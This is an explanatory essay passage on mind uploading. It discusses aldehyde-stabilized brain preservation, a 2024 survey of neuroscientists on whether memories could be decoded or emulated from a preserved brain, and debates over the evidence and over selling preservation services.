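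Uploaders could put off the question of what matters in the brain by preserving all of it now and letting later generations find out. In aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, technicians pump a fixative through the blood vessels of an anaesthetised animal's brain to lock its molecules in place quickly. Over about four hours they replace much of the water with a kind of antifreeze, then cool the brain to −135°C, where it turns solid without forming ice. Researchers have done this with whole rabbit and pig brains and found the fine structure well preserved.

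This is a sensible response to not knowing which molecules matter, because the method should keep most of them where they were. But it stops all activity and lets differences in electrical charge and chemical concentration fade. As with the disconnected chip, this is harmless only if nothing a person needs depended on what was lost. The procedure also kills the animal, so nobody can test it by waking the animal and seeing what it remembers.

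### What neuroscientists think

In 2010 Hayworth was confident about where memories are. In *Killed by Bad Philosophy* he imagined people a century from now saying that the best science of our time had "stated unequivocally" that neural circuitry contains all of a person's memories, skills and personality. *What is memory?*, a 2016 collection of expert views that includes Poo's, contains the similar claim that there is a "clear consensus" that memories are in particular groups of synapses.

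Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed neuroscientists in 2024 to test this claim. They emailed invitations to 4,103 working addresses and got 312 responses, of which 230 were complete. Thirty-three respondents came from a list of people who had published on the physical basis of memory, and the other 279 had presented work at a conference on computational and systems neuroscience.

| Question | Result |
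|---|---|
| Do long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, and not of molecular details? | 70.5% agreed |
| Could someone in theory read at least one specific memory from a static record of a whole brain, including its molecules? | 45.6% agreed, 32.1% disagreed |
| How likely is it that a successfully preserved brain would keep enough information to decode some memories? | Median 41% |
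| How likely is it that an emulation made from a static map of such a brain could reproduce the animal's long-term memory? | Median 40% |
| How likely is that if researchers had also recorded the living animal's brain cells? | Median 62% |

Most respondents agreed with Hayworth that connections and synapses matter most, but only a minority thought that a perfect static record would let someone read even a single memory. These answers are compatible, because synapses could hold a memory that nobody can interpret without knowing how the rest of the brain uses them. 46.5 percent of respondents said that reading a memory might also require measuring neural activity as it changes. Part of the disagreement may also be about what "storage" means. The Transmitter's *What makes memories last* describes molecular neuroscientists who think of storage as a set of strengthened synapses, and systems neuroscientists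 who think of it more abstractly, as computations performed by circuits.

Respondents did not agree on how fine a scan would have to be. Most thought it could ignore how atoms are arranged within molecules, but most also thought it would have to record the types and positions of at least some individual molecules. If they are right, an ordinary electron microscope scan would not be enough.

The answers clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent, so relatively few people held a view near the median of 41 percent. Respondents who gave high estimates also tended to expect high estimates from others, and those who gave low estimates tended to expect low ones. This may explain why Hayworth and Hendricks each wrote as though science was on his side.

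The figures also can't be very precise. Emulating an animal's long-term memory would take much more information than decoding a few memories, so it should be clearly less likely to work, yet the two medians are almost the same. Some respondents may think that a preserved brain keeps either nearly everything or nearly nothing, but many were probably guessing. In the comments, people who had agreed that memories are mainly in synapses added that it could "go either way" or called their answers "wild speculation".

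The survey has other limitations. Only about 8 percent of the people invited responded. One author works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which works on preserving people in the hope of reviving them later, and another has written a book arguing that we should abolish death. The invitation described the survey only as one about the neuroscience of memory, though, so enthusiasts for brain preservation had no special reason to reply. The memory specialists gave a median of 30 percent for decoding memories, against 50 percent for the others. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with so few specialists the survey could easily have missed a real one.

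The respondents' median dates for an even chance of emulation were 2045 for *C. elegans*, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. Sandberg, one of the main advocates of emulation, had earlier given an even chance of whole brain emulation by 2064. The neuroscientists are much less optimistic than Sandberg, but also much less pessimistic than Miller.

### Who has to prove what

Hayworth challenges sceptics to say exactly what an upload would need besides the connectome. This is fair as a reply to someone who says uploading is impossible, because not knowing which properties of neurons matter is no reason to think nobody could ever copy them. Kassan needed an argument beyond the brain's complexity.

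But Hayworth can't use the same challenge to show that a connectome is enough. If the engineers don't know whether charge or temperature carries the signal, one who copies only the charges can't demand that the others prove temperature matters. Anyone who says that a particular kind of scan would preserve a person needs evidence that it records everything important, and there currently isn't enough.

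Hendricks and Hayworth nearly agree about the sale of brain preservation. Hendricks has no objection to research on preserving brains, but he objects to selling the service, which he compares to selling tickets to Mars in 2015. Hayworth thinks companies should stop selling it until they have shown in animals that their methods work. Some customers had paid about $80,000, and after five years the company Alcor had not met the requirements of a prize that Hayworth set up to test such methods.

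Someone who is dying can't wait for proof, and might reasonably accept poor odds if the alternative is certain death. The survey's 40 percent covers only part of those odds, because respondents assumed ideal preservation and estimated only whether an emulation could reproduce memories. Suppose, for illustration, that there is also a 50 percent chance that a real brain is preserved that well, a 50 percent chance that anyone ever builds the emulation, and a 50 percent chance that it is conscious. The overall chance is then 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5 percent, and that leaves out whether the emulation would be the same person. Other people would choose very different numbers, and nobody has the evidence to show that they are wrong.

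The philosopher Hauskeller (2012), in *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, thinks the only way to find out whether a mind can exist on another substrate is to build an accurate emulation and see what happens. That may not be enough to test for consciousness, because the emulation would say it was conscious whether or not it was. The approach would work quite well for memory, and researchers could start with animals. They could teach a mouse the way through a maze, preserve and scan its brain, and see whether the emulated mouse knew the way. If it did, they could remove one feature of the model at a time until it got lost, to learn which features held the memory.
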